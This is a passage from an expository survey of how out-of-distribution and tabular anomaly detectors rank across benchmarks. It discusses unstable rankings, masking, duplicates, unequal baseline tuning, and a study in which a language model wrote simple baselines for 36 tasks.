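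They then estimated where the variation in AUROC came from. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of it. The pairing of detector and model accounted for another 21%, far more than either the detector or the model alone. For example, suppose detector A scores 90% on one model and 80% on another, while detector B scores 80% and 90%. Both detectors average 85%, as do both models, so all the variation comes from how they are paired. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near images, on which all the detectors struggled, the share due to pairing rose to 33%.

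Krumpl and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether some detectors rank consistently higher than others across the 56 models, and obtained a value of 467.97. Dividing this by 56 × 20 (the number of models times one less than the number of detectors) gives a Kendall's *W* of 0.42, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.41 between the rankings on any two models. Some detectors are generally better than others, but the ranking on one model only weakly predicts the ranking on another.

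Much of the instability came from detectors suited to ordinary training. ASH, ReAct and SCALE (a 2024 method that also adjusts internal signals) performed at or near their best on the original version of ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop and test detectors. Newer training methods change the signals these detectors rely on. SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its performance varied widely. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses statistical patterns from several layers of the network, had an average rank of 6.54 and lost only 1.74 points on average when the training changed.

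GRAM ranked sixteenth of the 19 detectors on near ImageNet images in OpenOOD. Krumpl and colleagues used another team's implementation, which follows the original method more closely, so GRAM's low rank in OpenOOD may have been partly due to the code rather than the method.

Maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked detectors on average, partly because it tends to mistake familiar images that are hard to classify, like the husky in the example, for unfamiliar ones. In the study, it separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. GRAM scored 89.7% in both cases.

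### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking methods once almost all of them do well on it. Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that scores on some benchmarks already exceeded 99%, and they saw little value in going from 99.2% to 99.4%. At that level, the ranking may depend more on chance than on quality, so even a perfect measure of quality could correlate poorly with the ranking.

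Detectors built on CLIP have the same problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) ran nine of them on an older test with easily distinguished images, and all nine scored between 90.4% and 94.8%. The paper introduces three harder tests. ImageNet-X splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides, so a dalmatian may be familiar and a Great Pyrenees unfamiliar. ImageNet-FS-X adds changes of style and image quality. Wilds-FS-X uses wildlife photographs from camera traps and satellite images of buildings and land.

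The detectors ranked differently on the harder tests. NegLabel, which compares each image with additional labels for things outside the known classes, came first on the older test, eighth on ImageNet-X and first again on the wildlife photographs. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of such things from a few examples, came first on ImageNet-X and last on the wildlife photographs. The rank correlation is 0.22 between the older test and ImageNet-X, and -0.43 between ImageNet-X and the wildlife photographs. With only nine detectors, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. No detector scored above 56.5% on the satellite images, so that test is too hard to separate them.

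Changing the style of the test images lowered all the detectors' scores but, unlike some other changes of test, barely changed their ranking. Noda and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, which use the same division of classes.

### Whether anything could predict the order

These results are evidence against the view that citations are a good enough guide to quality. The same detector may rank first on one dataset and near the bottom on another, and its paper's citation count can't reflect that difference. Someone who chose ASH or KNN because it is well known could have made a good choice or a very bad one, depending on the images.

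Every other fixed fact about a paper, such as its age, its venue or its authors' reputation, has the same weakness as its citation count, because it also puts the detectors in a single order. In the Krumpl study, even the best single ranking of the 21 detectors, worked out with full knowledge of the results, would have an average rank correlation of at most 0.65 (the square root of *W*) with the rankings on the 56 models. If citation counts reached 0.3, that would be almost half the maximum, and comparing it with a perfect correlation of 1 would greatly understate how well they did.

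A classifier's accuracy doesn't reliably predict detection performance either, although many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are better for detection. Across all of Krumpl and colleagues' models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.04. It was 0.38 among models up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (about 76%), and slightly negative above that.

Results from a similar task can predict a detector's rank well. The four worst of the 19 detectors on near out-of-distribution images for the full ImageNet were also the four worst for its 200-class subset, in the same order. That information can't be learned from a detector's fame or from a single overall ranking. Krumpl and colleagues advise people with an ordinarily trained model to trust the leaders of established benchmarks. For models with unusual training, they recommend either detectors such as KNN and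 GRAM, whose scores depend less on particular internal signals, or a new test on the model itself.

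## Whether popular anomaly detectors perform best

OOD detectors usually build on a trained classifier, but many anomaly detectors need only a table of numbers, with a row for each case and a column for each measurement. Researchers have been inventing and comparing such detectors since the 1990s, so the popular ones have been tested independently many times. Some ranked near the top and others near the bottom. LOF, one of the best known, has ranked near the top in some tests and near the bottom in others.

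### How four popular detectors score a point

The *k*-nearest neighbours (kNN) method scores a point by averaging its distances to the *k* closest points. The user chooses *k*, often between 5 and 30. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) distinguishes kNN from *k*th-nearest neighbour, which uses only the distance to the farthest of those *k* points.

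Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities are about equal, and a higher score means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed it in *LOF* (2000) to measure the degree to which a point is an outlier, which earlier work had treated as a yes-or-no property.

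Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value in a randomly chosen column until points end up alone. It repeats this process many times and gives higher scores to points that it isolates quickly, because unusual points tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. An extended version also makes slanted cuts that combine several columns.

Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map each row to a point in a new space, so that the training data fit inside as small a sphere as possible. A row that maps far from the sphere's centre gets a high anomaly score.

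Which of these detectors works best depends partly on whether the anomalies are global or local. A global anomaly is far from all the normal data, while a local anomaly is unusual only compared with the points around it. Suppose the normal points form two clusters, with neighbours 1 unit apart in the dense cluster and 10 units apart in the sparse one. A point 50 units from both clusters is a global anomaly, and kNN easily finds it. A point 5 units from the dense cluster is a local anomaly. Its kNN score is about 5, lower than the 10 or so of an ordinary point in the sparse cluster, so kNN misses it. LOF roughly divides each distance by the typical distance among the point's neighbours, which gives about 5 for the anomaly and about 1 for ordinary points in either cluster.

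### Two large comparisons

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, ten of which they made from images and text. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than the others. The other 16 learned from labels, and with labels for 1% of the anomalies, most of those designed for partly labelled data beat the best unsupervised algorithm. For someone who can label a few anomalies, doing so may therefore help more than finding the best unsupervised detector.

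No detector won overall, but some did much better than others on particular kinds of anomaly. Han and colleagues also built datasets that each contained one kind of artificial anomaly. For local anomalies, they fitted a model to the normal data and then drew points from a more spread-out version of it. For global ones, they drew values at random from a range slightly wider than that of the normal data. Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that LOF did best on the local anomalies despite a lower overall rank, and that kNN did best on the global ones. Deep SVDD came last on the global anomalies, just behind DAGMM, the only other unsupervised neural network in the test. ADBench isn't a fully independent test of every method, since two of its creators had helped invent the detectors COPOD and ECOD.

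Bouman and colleagues did find significant differences. The final version of their study, published in 2024, covers 33 unsupervised algorithms. They started with 52 datasets and dropped two on which nearly every algorithm did little better than guessing. They ran each algorithm with a range of sensible settings and averaged the results, because people who use these methods usually have no labels for tuning them. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the algorithms.

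| Detector | Year introduced | Overall rank of 33 | All datasets | "Local" datasets | "Global" datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 2019 | 1 | 77.0% | 64.6% | 84.9% |
| Isolation forest | 2008 | 3 | 75.9% | 63.7% | 83.7% |
| kNN | 2000 | 8 | 74.1% | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| LOF | 2000 | 26 | 61.7% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 2018 | 27 | 59.6% | 55.4% | 62.1% |

Extended isolation forest significantly outperformed 14 of the other algorithms. kNN had the highest average of all 33 algorithms on the local datasets, even though it can miss local anomalies, as described above. Bouman and colleagues conclude that people with this sort of data need only those two methods.

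In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Bouman and colleagues found a different winner, *k*th-nearest neighbour, which significantly beat more rivals than any other algorithm did. Even then, extended isolation forest had a slightly higher average AUROC (77.3% against 76.9%). Between the two versions, they added an algorithm, changed some of the datasets and stopped removing duplicate rows.

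Duplicates can make a nearest-neighbour method fail. The http dataset records network connections and contains 2,211 anomalies. Only 72 were left in the 2023 version after duplicates were removed, so each distinct anomaly had appeared about 31 times on average. If an anomaly has 30 identical copies and *k* is 20, all of its nearest neighbours are at a distance of zero, and kNN scores it as perfectly normal. With the duplicates included, kNN had an AUROC of 15% on this dataset, far worse than guessing, while isolation forest had 100%. Scoring 15% instead of 100% on this one dataset lowers kNN's average over 50 datasets by 1.7 points, more than half of its gap to extended isolation forest.

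Neither way of handling duplicates is clearly wrong, because thousands of identical records might be a recording error or a single attack repeated thousands of times. But the choice can evidently affect which method ranks first in the largest comparison of its kind.

### Why LOF did well in 2016 and badly later

Campos and colleagues compared twelve detectors in 2016 and found that LOF significantly outperformed several of the others. But LOF ranked 26th of 33 in Bouman and colleagues' study. At least four differences between the studies help explain the different results.

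Campos and colleagues tested only methods based on nearest neighbours, so they did not compare LOF with isolation forest. Gu and colleagues noticed similar gaps in two other well-known comparisons. One tested nearest-neighbour methods without isolation forest or similar ensembles, and the other tested those ensembles without kNN. A method can keep its reputation for a long time if comparisons leave out its strongest rivals.

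The 2016 study also used few datasets, and anomalies made up only a small share of each. Bouman and colleagues consider this the most likely reason LOF did well. LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it performs poorly when anomalies form groups, a problem called masking. Suppose LOF uses 10 neighbours. If three anomalies sit together, most of each one's neighbours are distant normal points in much denser areas, so the anomalies get high scores. If 30 anomalies sit together, all of each one's neighbours are anomalies in equally dense areas, so their scores are low. LOF can even give high scores to normal points near such a group, because the group is denser than their own surroundings.

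On a dataset of breast tumours in which 35% of the cases are anomalies, LOF had an AUROC of 40%, against 99% for isolation forest and 98% for kNN. The result for kNN suggests that the anomalies were more spread out than the normal cases. kNN could detect them by their larger distances to one another, but LOF cancels out such differences by comparing each point with its neighbours.

The mix of anomalies also affected the rankings. Bouman and colleagues classed 17 of their 50 datasets as local and 32 as global, and left one unclassified. On the local datasets alone, LOF would have ranked eighth. However, they sorted the datasets by which algorithms did well on them, so this method itself creates some of the contrast between the two groups.

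Two of the datasets allow a cleaner comparison because earlier researchers made both from the same collection of handwritten digits. They chose different digits as normal and anomalous for each dataset, which produced local anomalies in one and global anomalies in the other.

| Detector | Digits with local anomalies | Digits with global anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 98% | 98% |
| LOF | 98% | 72% |
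| Isolation forest | 80% | 93% |

As expected, LOF beats isolation forest on the first dataset and loses to it on the second, while kNN does well on both. But anomalies make up 0.15% of the first dataset and 11% of the second, so masking, where anomalies make each other look normal, may account for part of LOF's drop.

The last difference is tuning. Bouman and colleagues averaged each method's performance over settings, whereas they say Campos and colleagues used the results to choose settings. Choosing settings this way favors a method that is excellent with the right *k* and poor with the wrong one. Average performance is closer to what a user without labels can expect.

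LOF also does better on some datasets than its average suggests. Gu and colleagues found it weaker than the other methods they tested on 23 ordinary datasets, but it beat both kNN and isolation forest on three datasets with more than 600 columns. On one of these, a set of spoken letters, LOF's AUROC was 78.5%, against 71.6% for kNN and 56.0% for isolation forest. They expected isolation forest to do badly there because its random cuts are likely to miss many of the columns.

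LOF's reputation is therefore justified, but only for some kinds of data. It is easy to beat on datasets full of grouped, global anomalies, so it is a poor choice as the only baseline there.

### A comparison of methods chosen for their popularity

*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing popularity directly. It covers twelve methods. Nine are recent neural networks, drawn from highly cited papers published since 2016 and some newer ones that claimed leading results. The other three are older baselines, chosen by reputation, citations and how often other papers had used them for comparison. They are LOF, the one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the normal data) and a plain autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds each row, and treats large errors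 as suspicious).

They first compared the scores that earlier papers had reported, and found that the numbers often didn't match. Most of those papers used the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged cases that really are anomalies, and recall (*R*) is the share of anomalies that the detector flags:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

DSEBM's inventors reported an F1 of 0.84 for their neural network method on a dataset of thyroid patients. A later paper by a rival method's inventors reported 0.15 for DSEBM on the same data, and Alvarez and colleagues measured 0.24. Two other papers copied the rival paper's results for DSEBM and one-class support vector machines. Such copying can spread an unrepresentative score.

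Some papers had also calculated F1 for the normal cases instead of the anomalies. Suppose 25 of 1,000 cases are anomalous, and a detector flags 25 cases, 10 of them correctly. Its precision and recall for anomalies are both 40%, so its F1 is 0.40. But it also correctly leaves 960 of the 975 normal cases unflagged, so its F1 for the normal class is about 0.98. For one method with reported scores of 0.91 and 0.99 on two medical datasets, Alvarez and colleagues obtained 0.47 and 0.60 when they calculated F1 for the anomalies.

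They then ran all twelve methods on five datasets under the same protocol, and no method came first on all five. On both medical datasets, the older baselines beat most of the neural networks. Deep SVDD had the lowest F1 on three of the five datasets, including the thyroid data, where it scored 0.13 and LOF scored 0.69. But a newer neural network, NeuTraLAD, came first on the thyroid data with 0.73 and did better than average on all five datasets.

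LOF did much better here than in Bouman and colleagues' study, finishing in the top four on three of the five datasets. One likely reason is that Alvarez and colleagues trained every method on normal cases only. LOF then compares each test case with normal data, so similar anomalies can't make each other look normal. Both results may be accurate, because the two studies tested LOF on different tasks.

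Deep SVDD did badly in all three studies, but its inventors didn't design it for tables. Bouman and colleagues think that the main advantage of neural networks is extracting useful features from images, and that they lose this advantage on tables. They add that the networks' settings are hard to choose without labels, and that many of the datasets are probably too small. These results show that Deep SVDD is a weak baseline for tables, but they are little evidence of how it does on photographs.

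*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) had already expressed suspicion about the growing number of neural network methods, each presented as better than the last. It suggested that some were overspecialised or poorly tested, and attributed the conflicting results to differences in the context of each test.

Alvarez and colleagues found that popularity didn't guarantee good performance. But they deliberately chose well-known or apparently leading methods, so their results can't show whether obscure ones would have done better.

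### Matching performance to citations

Bouman and colleagues' ranking seems ideal for the rank correlation described earlier, since it covers 33 methods under one protocol. The correlation also needs citation counts for the same methods, from a single source and from before the study appeared, which Bouman and colleagues don't provide. Using later counts or a mix of sources would make the result little more than a guess.

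At least one anomaly detection method, LOF, is clearly famous. DBScholar, a website that ranks papers in database research, puts Breunig and colleagues' LOF paper 143rd, in the top 1%. The ranking uses PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers. But one famous method isn't enough to establish a correlation between popularity and performance.

Even good citation counts would have the same problem as with maximum logit, because authors credit the same method to different papers. Bouman and colleagues credit kNN and *k*th-nearest neighbour to the same paper from 2000, while Gu and colleagues cite a separate paper for each. For autoencoders, Bouman and colleagues cite a paper from 1995, and Alvarez and colleagues cite papers from 2017 and 2018. Röchner and colleagues at one point credit isolation forest to a 2013 paper that applied it to streaming data, five years after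 the method was introduced. Popular methods probably lose more citations this way, since they have more variants and applications for authors to cite instead.

Versions of a method can also perform very differently. CBLOF, a 2003 method that clusters the data before scoring it, came last in Bouman and colleagues' study with an average AUROC of 51.5%. A 2012 variant that drops the weighting by cluster size came ninth with 74.0%. If authors use the variant but cite the original, they add to the citation count of the lowest-ranked method instead of one of the better ones.

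Age is easier to check, because Bouman and colleagues list a publication year for each method. Across all 33 methods, the rank correlation between age and average AUROC is 0.03, so older methods did about as well as newer ones. The ten best include four from 2018 or later and three from 2000 or earlier. The minimum covariance determinant, a statistical method from 1999, ranks second. It finds the most tightly packed part of the data and measures how far each point lies from it.

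Older methods are therefore unlikely to make citations seem to predict performance worse than they do here, although they could among OOD detectors on far ImageNet images. But the comparison may still favor old methods, because those that researchers still use after 20 years are probably better than the ones they have forgotten, while recent methods haven't gone through the same selection.

LOF and *k*th-nearest neighbour would be a natural pair to compare because they appeared at the same conference in 2000. LOF's average AUROC was 61.7%, compared with 74.5% for *k*th-nearest neighbour. If LOF turned out to have more citations despite its lower average, neither age nor venue could explain why.

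As with OOD detectors, citation counts can't fully predict performance because the algorithms rank differently on different kinds of data. Across the 33 algorithms, the rankings on local and global datasets have a rank correlation of -0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero, so no single ranking could have an average correlation above about 0.66 with the two. The way Bouman and colleagues sorted the datasets probably makes this limit look somewhat lower than it is.

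### Whether the benchmarks reward the right thing

Röchner and colleagues argue that progress in anomaly detection has stalled because of how researchers test detectors. To make their point, they invented a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles. It scores each row by the fraction of columns whose values fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data, so a row with three extreme values in 20 columns scores 0.15.

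Quantiles was trained on normal cases only and compared with four established or recent methods on ADBench's datasets. It had the second-best average rank, behind a 2024 method called DTE and slightly ahead of a one-class support vector machine, Deep SVDD and another neural network. The differences between Quantiles and the others weren't statistically significant.

But Quantiles can't detect some kinds of anomaly. If the normal points form a ring, an anomaly in the empty centre has ordinary horizontal and vertical positions, so Quantiles gives it a score of zero. A good average on ADBench may therefore show mainly that a method detects extreme values. Bouman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. ECOD, which also checks each column separately for extreme values, ranked fifth on their global datasets and 29th on the local ones.

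Röchner and colleagues want researchers to replace the single average with separate tests for different scenarios, such as finding rapidly changing fraud in near real time or diverse errors in medical records. They think a few dozen scenarios at most would cover most uses. They also worry that researchers can tune new methods to the public benchmarks, whose anomalies everyone knows. To avoid this, they suggest following the example of a physics challenge whose organisers kept the anomalies private.

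They consider the objection that large collections of datasets give everyone a common reference point, and that researchers can look for patterns in the results afterwards. They reply that such searches turn up chance patterns, and that correcting for this can hide real ones. Another objection is that having more ways to score detectors makes it easier to pick a favourable one. They agree that this is a danger, but propose that the field choose a measure for each scenario in advance.

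The near-zero correlation between detectors' age and performance gives some support to the claim that progress has stalled, but it covers only tabular data. Röchner and colleagues overstate their case when they cite Bouman and colleagues among surveys that found no significant overall difference between algorithms, because Bouman and colleagues found many significant differences. Quantiles was also compared with only four other detectors, which didn't include kNN or isolation forest. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences in a benchmark average, but it doesn't show that all detectors are equally good.

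A more basic problem with image benchmarks is that detectors can rate the anomalies as more normal than the normal images. Researchers often turn a labelled collection into an anomaly test by treating one class as anomalous and the rest as normal, then repeating this for every class. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) ran kNN, isolation forest and LOF on three collections with ten classes each. On CIFAR-10, the detectors rated the anomalies as more normal for 43% of the classes on average when using raw pixels, and for 50% when using features from a neural network trained only on the normal images.

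This happens because the nine normal classes are so varied that images from the tenth can lie closer to the bulk of the normal data than many normal images do. Ascárate and colleagues measured the overlap as the share of each image's nearest neighbours that belonged to a different class. It was 76% for CIFAR-10 pixels and 24% for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures on which only 3% of the results came out backwards.

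Reversing a detector's scores would fix its results on the classes it ranks backwards but worsen its results on the others. In real use, nobody can tell whether to reverse the scores, because nobody knows in advance what kind of anomaly will appear. A stronger detector might score above 50% on every class, but Ascárate and colleagues argue that it could do so by exploiting quirks of the test, without learning any general idea of what is unusual.

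Averages over such classes can make very different detectors look identical. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 80% on five classes and 20% on the other five, while detector B has 60% and 40%. Both average 50%, the same as guessing, even though A responds much more strongly to whatever separates the classes. Adding one more class of the first kind would put A ahead, while adding one of the second kind would put B ahead. A correlation between citations and this ranking would therefore depend on which classes the test included.

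Bouman and colleagues ran into a related problem with tabular data. On a few datasets, no algorithm had an AUROC above 60%, and some were below 40%. They swapped the labels on two of these datasets because the group labelled as normal was more varied than the supposed anomalies. Swapping labels turns an AUROC of 30% into 70% and reverses the order of the algorithms on that dataset. Two datasets out of 50 have little effect on an overall ranking, but in a study with only five, the same decision could change which algorithm ranks first.

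Ascárate and colleagues don't compare the three detectors with one another. They tested only raw pixels and one kind of learned feature, and better features might separate the classes more cleanly. They don't reject this kind of test, but they recommend that researchers report the overlap between classes and how often the scores come out backwards before treating the results as evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies.

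## How authors decide what to compare with

A detector can do badly in independent tests and still appear as a baseline in new papers. Authors usually choose baselines under a deadline, and besides performance, they consider what reviewers will expect, what earlier papers used, what they can run in time and which scores they can copy.

### Expectations and habits

Reviewers often complain that a paper lacks an important baseline. According to Bedi and colleagues, the requested methods often surprise authors, who have not come across them because their searches were incomplete and the number of papers is growing rapidly. Reviewers can only ask for methods they know, so they probably ask for famous ones more often. Authors who expect this have a reason to include a famous method even if it is mediocre.

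Finding the right baselines is hard even with AI tools. *LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) started with 121,048 papers from 17 leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and used a language model to extract 164,948 links. Each link connects a method's paper to another paper that used the method as a baseline. Some baselines were so widely reused that Wu and colleagues had to split the largest clusters of papers before they could use the network. About 42% of the papers remaining in the network had no link to a later paper that used their method as a baseline, partly because many were recent.

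They then gave 19 search tools short descriptions of a paper and checked whether the tools found its neighbours in the network, including some several links away. The best tool, an AI agent that keeps revising its searches, found 32% of the targets in its first 20 results, and 36% of those directly linked to the paper. Google Scholar found under 8%. The network only records which comparisons authors made, so a tool that found a better but neglected baseline would not score any higher for it.

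An easier approach is to copy the list from a recent paper. *RecBaselines2023* (2023) lists the baselines in 903 papers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. The papers used about six baselines each. When the researchers hid part of a paper's list, recommendation algorithms could predict the missing baselines from the rest. This fits the idea that authors choose baselines out of habit, but authors working on the same problem would also tend to choose the same suitable methods.

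Habit can keep a weak baseline in use. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) reports that researchers often treat a neural network method called NCF as a competitive baseline, though it is often no better than simple, well-known techniques. Researchers also reused small datasets without asking whether the data was representative. Some copied settings that an earlier paper had found best, even when that paper had used different data.

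Authors often compared their methods only with complex machine learning methods. Reviewers may encourage this. Some machine learning researchers complain that reviewers favour complicated methods over simple ones that work.

### Recognising baselines automatically

Bedi and colleagues wanted to build a system that recommends baselines. They first trained a classifier to identify the baselines in existing papers, using 2,075 papers that their annotators had labelled. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on 125 papers that both had read.

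Simple rules don't work well for identifying which references are baselines. About 73% of the baselines appeared in an experiments section, but only 23% of the references in those sections were baselines. Of the references in tables, 72% were baselines, but only 18% of all the baselines appeared in tables.

The classifier processes the ten sentences around a citation and compares the citation with the paper's title and abstract. It also uses the sections where the citation appears, signal words such as "outperform", and the cited paper's total citation count. Bedi and colleagues added the count because they expected authors to choose popular papers as baselines more often.

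They report an overall F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the best earlier system, but this is the average of 0.97 for ordinary references and 0.63 for baselines. In a typical 1,000 references, 89 would be baselines. The classifier would correctly flag 51 of them, miss the other 38, and wrongly flag about 23 ordinary references.

Bedi and colleagues don't report how the classifier performs without the citation count, so their results can't show whether the count helped. Even if it did, the count may include citations that a paper received after others chose it as a baseline, or because they did. A study of how authors choose would need the count from just before each choice. Liu and colleagues found that contrasted works had fewer citations than works merely mentioned, which gives some reason to doubt that popularity is a strong clue to which papers authors choose as baselines.

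### A field with few shared comparisons

Researchers who study pruning have few baselines in common. Pruning shrinks a neural network by removing some of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, ideally with little loss of accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers and traced which of the others each one compared with.

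More than a quarter of the papers compared with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared with only one. Nearly all compared with three or fewer. Blalock and colleagues found dozens of recent methods that no later study had used as baselines. Authors also ignored most work from before 2010, and several reinvented parts of it. For example, a 2015 paper reintroduced a 1989 idea, removing the smallest parameters.

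Readers couldn't make the missing comparisons from the published scores, because the 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs. The most common pairing of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers. Three papers even reported different numbers of operations for the same network (371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion).

Blalock and colleagues also showed by experiment that copied scores can mislead. They trained two copies of one network with different training settings, then pruned each copy in two ways. Global pruning removes the smallest parameters anywhere in the network, while layerwise pruning removes the smallest in each layer. On the same copy, layerwise pruning never did better than global pruning. But layerwise pruning of the second copy appeared to beat global pruning of the first, even when they measured only the change in accuracy from the unpruned network. An author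 who copied a rival's reported change in accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layerwise method was better.

Differences in training after pruning affected results almost as much as the choice of pruning method did. Many papers reported improvements of much less than one percentage point, so a slightly better training schedule could make a new method look best.

### Unequal tuning

Suppose an older detector and a new one each have one adjustable setting with three possible values. Their AUROCs are as follows:

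| Setting | Older detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 84% | 83% |
| Second value | 87% | 86% |
| Third value | 90% | 88% |

If the authors tune their own detector but leave the older one at its default settings, the new one scores higher, 88% to 84%. The older one scores higher if they tune both, 90% to 88%, and by one point if they tune neither.

Published papers rarely give enough detail to rule this out. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) examined papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. In 73% of them, the authors discussed how they had tuned their own model. None reported the best settings for the baselines, and 94% didn't list which baseline settings they had tried. Poor record-keeping could explain this, but authors who had tuned their baselines would have had those settings available. Tuning many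 baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks, according to the study.

Studies that compare only existing methods can have the same problem. *FairPrep* (2019) criticises an earlier comparison of ways to make classifiers fairer. The researchers who ran that comparison tuned the fairness methods but left the underlying learning algorithms on their default settings, which might not suit the data.

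Authors need to spend similar effort tuning each method, because a comparison may still be unfair if every method gets some tuning but one gets more. *REFORMS* cites evidence that a longer search for settings can significantly improve a model's performance.

The organisers of a competition on machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular training data, deliberately favoured the older methods. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) explains that they chose the settings for leading existing methods by the competition's final score, to give those methods a fair chance against the new entries. This tuning took a lot of computation. They also tuned old and new methods on a second dataset, trying 27 combinations of settings per method (three values for each of three settings), but still didn't always find good ones.

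Choosing settings by the final test score normally breaks a basic rule of machine learning, because it makes a method look better than it will be on new data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that doing so harms a comparison less if researchers do it for every method. In experiments with 36,000 trained models, tuning on the test data gave a model an advantage over rivals tuned on separate data, but the rankings barely changed when researchers tuned all the models on the test data. The scores could still be too high, so someone deciding whether to rely on a detector would need a separate test.

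The maximum softmax probability baseline has no settings that affect its AUROC, so the tuning on test images that Zhang and colleagues found in earlier papers could help only the methods it was compared with.

### Missing datasets and measures

Authors can choose a fair set of baselines, tune them well and still mislead readers by leaving out a dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on near images, a training method called LogitNorm beat maximum softmax probability by 4.3 points for CIFAR-10 but lost to it by 1.8 points for CIFAR-100. A paper that reported only CIFAR-10, as some do, would make LogitNorm look like a clear improvement.

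Leaving out a measure has a similar effect. A model may set a record for accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data while becoming worse calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Reporting only accuracy makes this trade-off look like progress. The best papers improve one measure without harming the others, or gain a lot on one and lose only a little on another.

OOD detectors that require retraining the classifier can involve such a trade. In the same tests, CSI had an AUROC of 89.5% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% for maximum softmax probability. But retraining lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.1% to 91.2%. Someone who needs the classifier mainly to sort familiar images might prefer the older method.

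### Simple baselines written by a language model

Authors sometimes omit simple baselines because building a good one for a new task takes work. In Ellington's study, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 did that work for 36 tasks with a published deep learning method. It made five separate attempts at each task, each time writing one script that could run for up to 30 minutes on an ordinary processor and couldn't use pretrained models.

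Ellington measured how much of the published method's advantage each baseline recovered:

(*B* - *T*)/(*D* - *T*)

Here *B* is the baseline's score, *D* is the published deep learning method's score, and *T* is the score of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the most common class. If the trivial rule is right 60% of the time, the published method 90% and the baseline 87%, the baseline recovers 27 of the 30 points, or 90%.

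The automatic baselines recovered a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the published method's advantage. The median attempt matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the advantage on six. Twenty-three of the 180 attempts produced no usable predictions, and counting them as zero would lower the mean to 79.6% without changing the median.

Some of these baselines weren't very simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used a software package for neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The model also had access to the published score for most tasks, and its own training may have included the papers or data. Memorization probably wasn't the main reason for its success, because on nine tasks the median fell from 88% with the paper's text and data to 17% when Ellington removed the text and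 the training data.

These results show that authors and reviewers could check with little effort whether a complicated method is necessary. They don't mean that a third of deep learning papers in science add nothing, because the sample is small and includes only studies with public data, and a method can contribute something other than a better score. Ellington also compared the baselines with published scores, without rerunning the deep learning methods under the same limits.

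The same approach should work for anomaly detection, where researchers can score a new detector on existing data. It would be less reliable for defences against adversarial examples, because a defence's score depends on how strong the attack is.

### Comparing with 34 detectors at once

A shared codebase lets authors include far more baselines than they could build themselves. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) used the OpenOOD benchmark to compare their detector with 34 others. RankOOD trains a classifier to rank its classes in a consistent order for each top class, and treats departures from that order as signs that an image is unfamiliar. For a photograph of a cat, the classifier might usually rank "dog" second and "truck" last. An unfamiliar image may also get "cat" as its top class, but the rest of the order is less likely to match.

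The main tables in *RankOOD* include only the 20 baselines that reached the top five in at least one setting. The supplement gives the results for all 34. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector are well known but appear only in the supplement. Maximum softmax probability barely qualified for the main tables, with the fifth-best error rate among existing methods on near images for CIFAR-100.

The tables also show that a detector's rank can depend on the measure. Besides AUROC, Denipitiyage and colleagues report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On near images for CIFAR-100, RankOOD ranks second of the 35 detectors by this error rate but tenth by AUROC. On near images for the 200-class ImageNet subset, it ranks first by both. The paper describes RankOOD's lead on that subset as a 4.3% reduction in the error rate, from 52.3% to 50.05%,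 or about two percentage points.

Denipitiyage and colleagues evidently didn't rerun most of the baselines. For 31 of the 34, the AUROC figures match those in Zhang and colleagues' tables to two decimal places, and the supplement marks some results as missing because OpenOOD doesn't report them. Copying scores is more defensible here than in pruning research, because all the methods use the same test images and network design.

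Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier behind most of these baselines for 100 passes through the data, while Denipitiyage and colleagues trained theirs for 300 or 500. The extra training might explain part of RankOOD's advantage. Training a few of the strongest baselines just as long would show how much.

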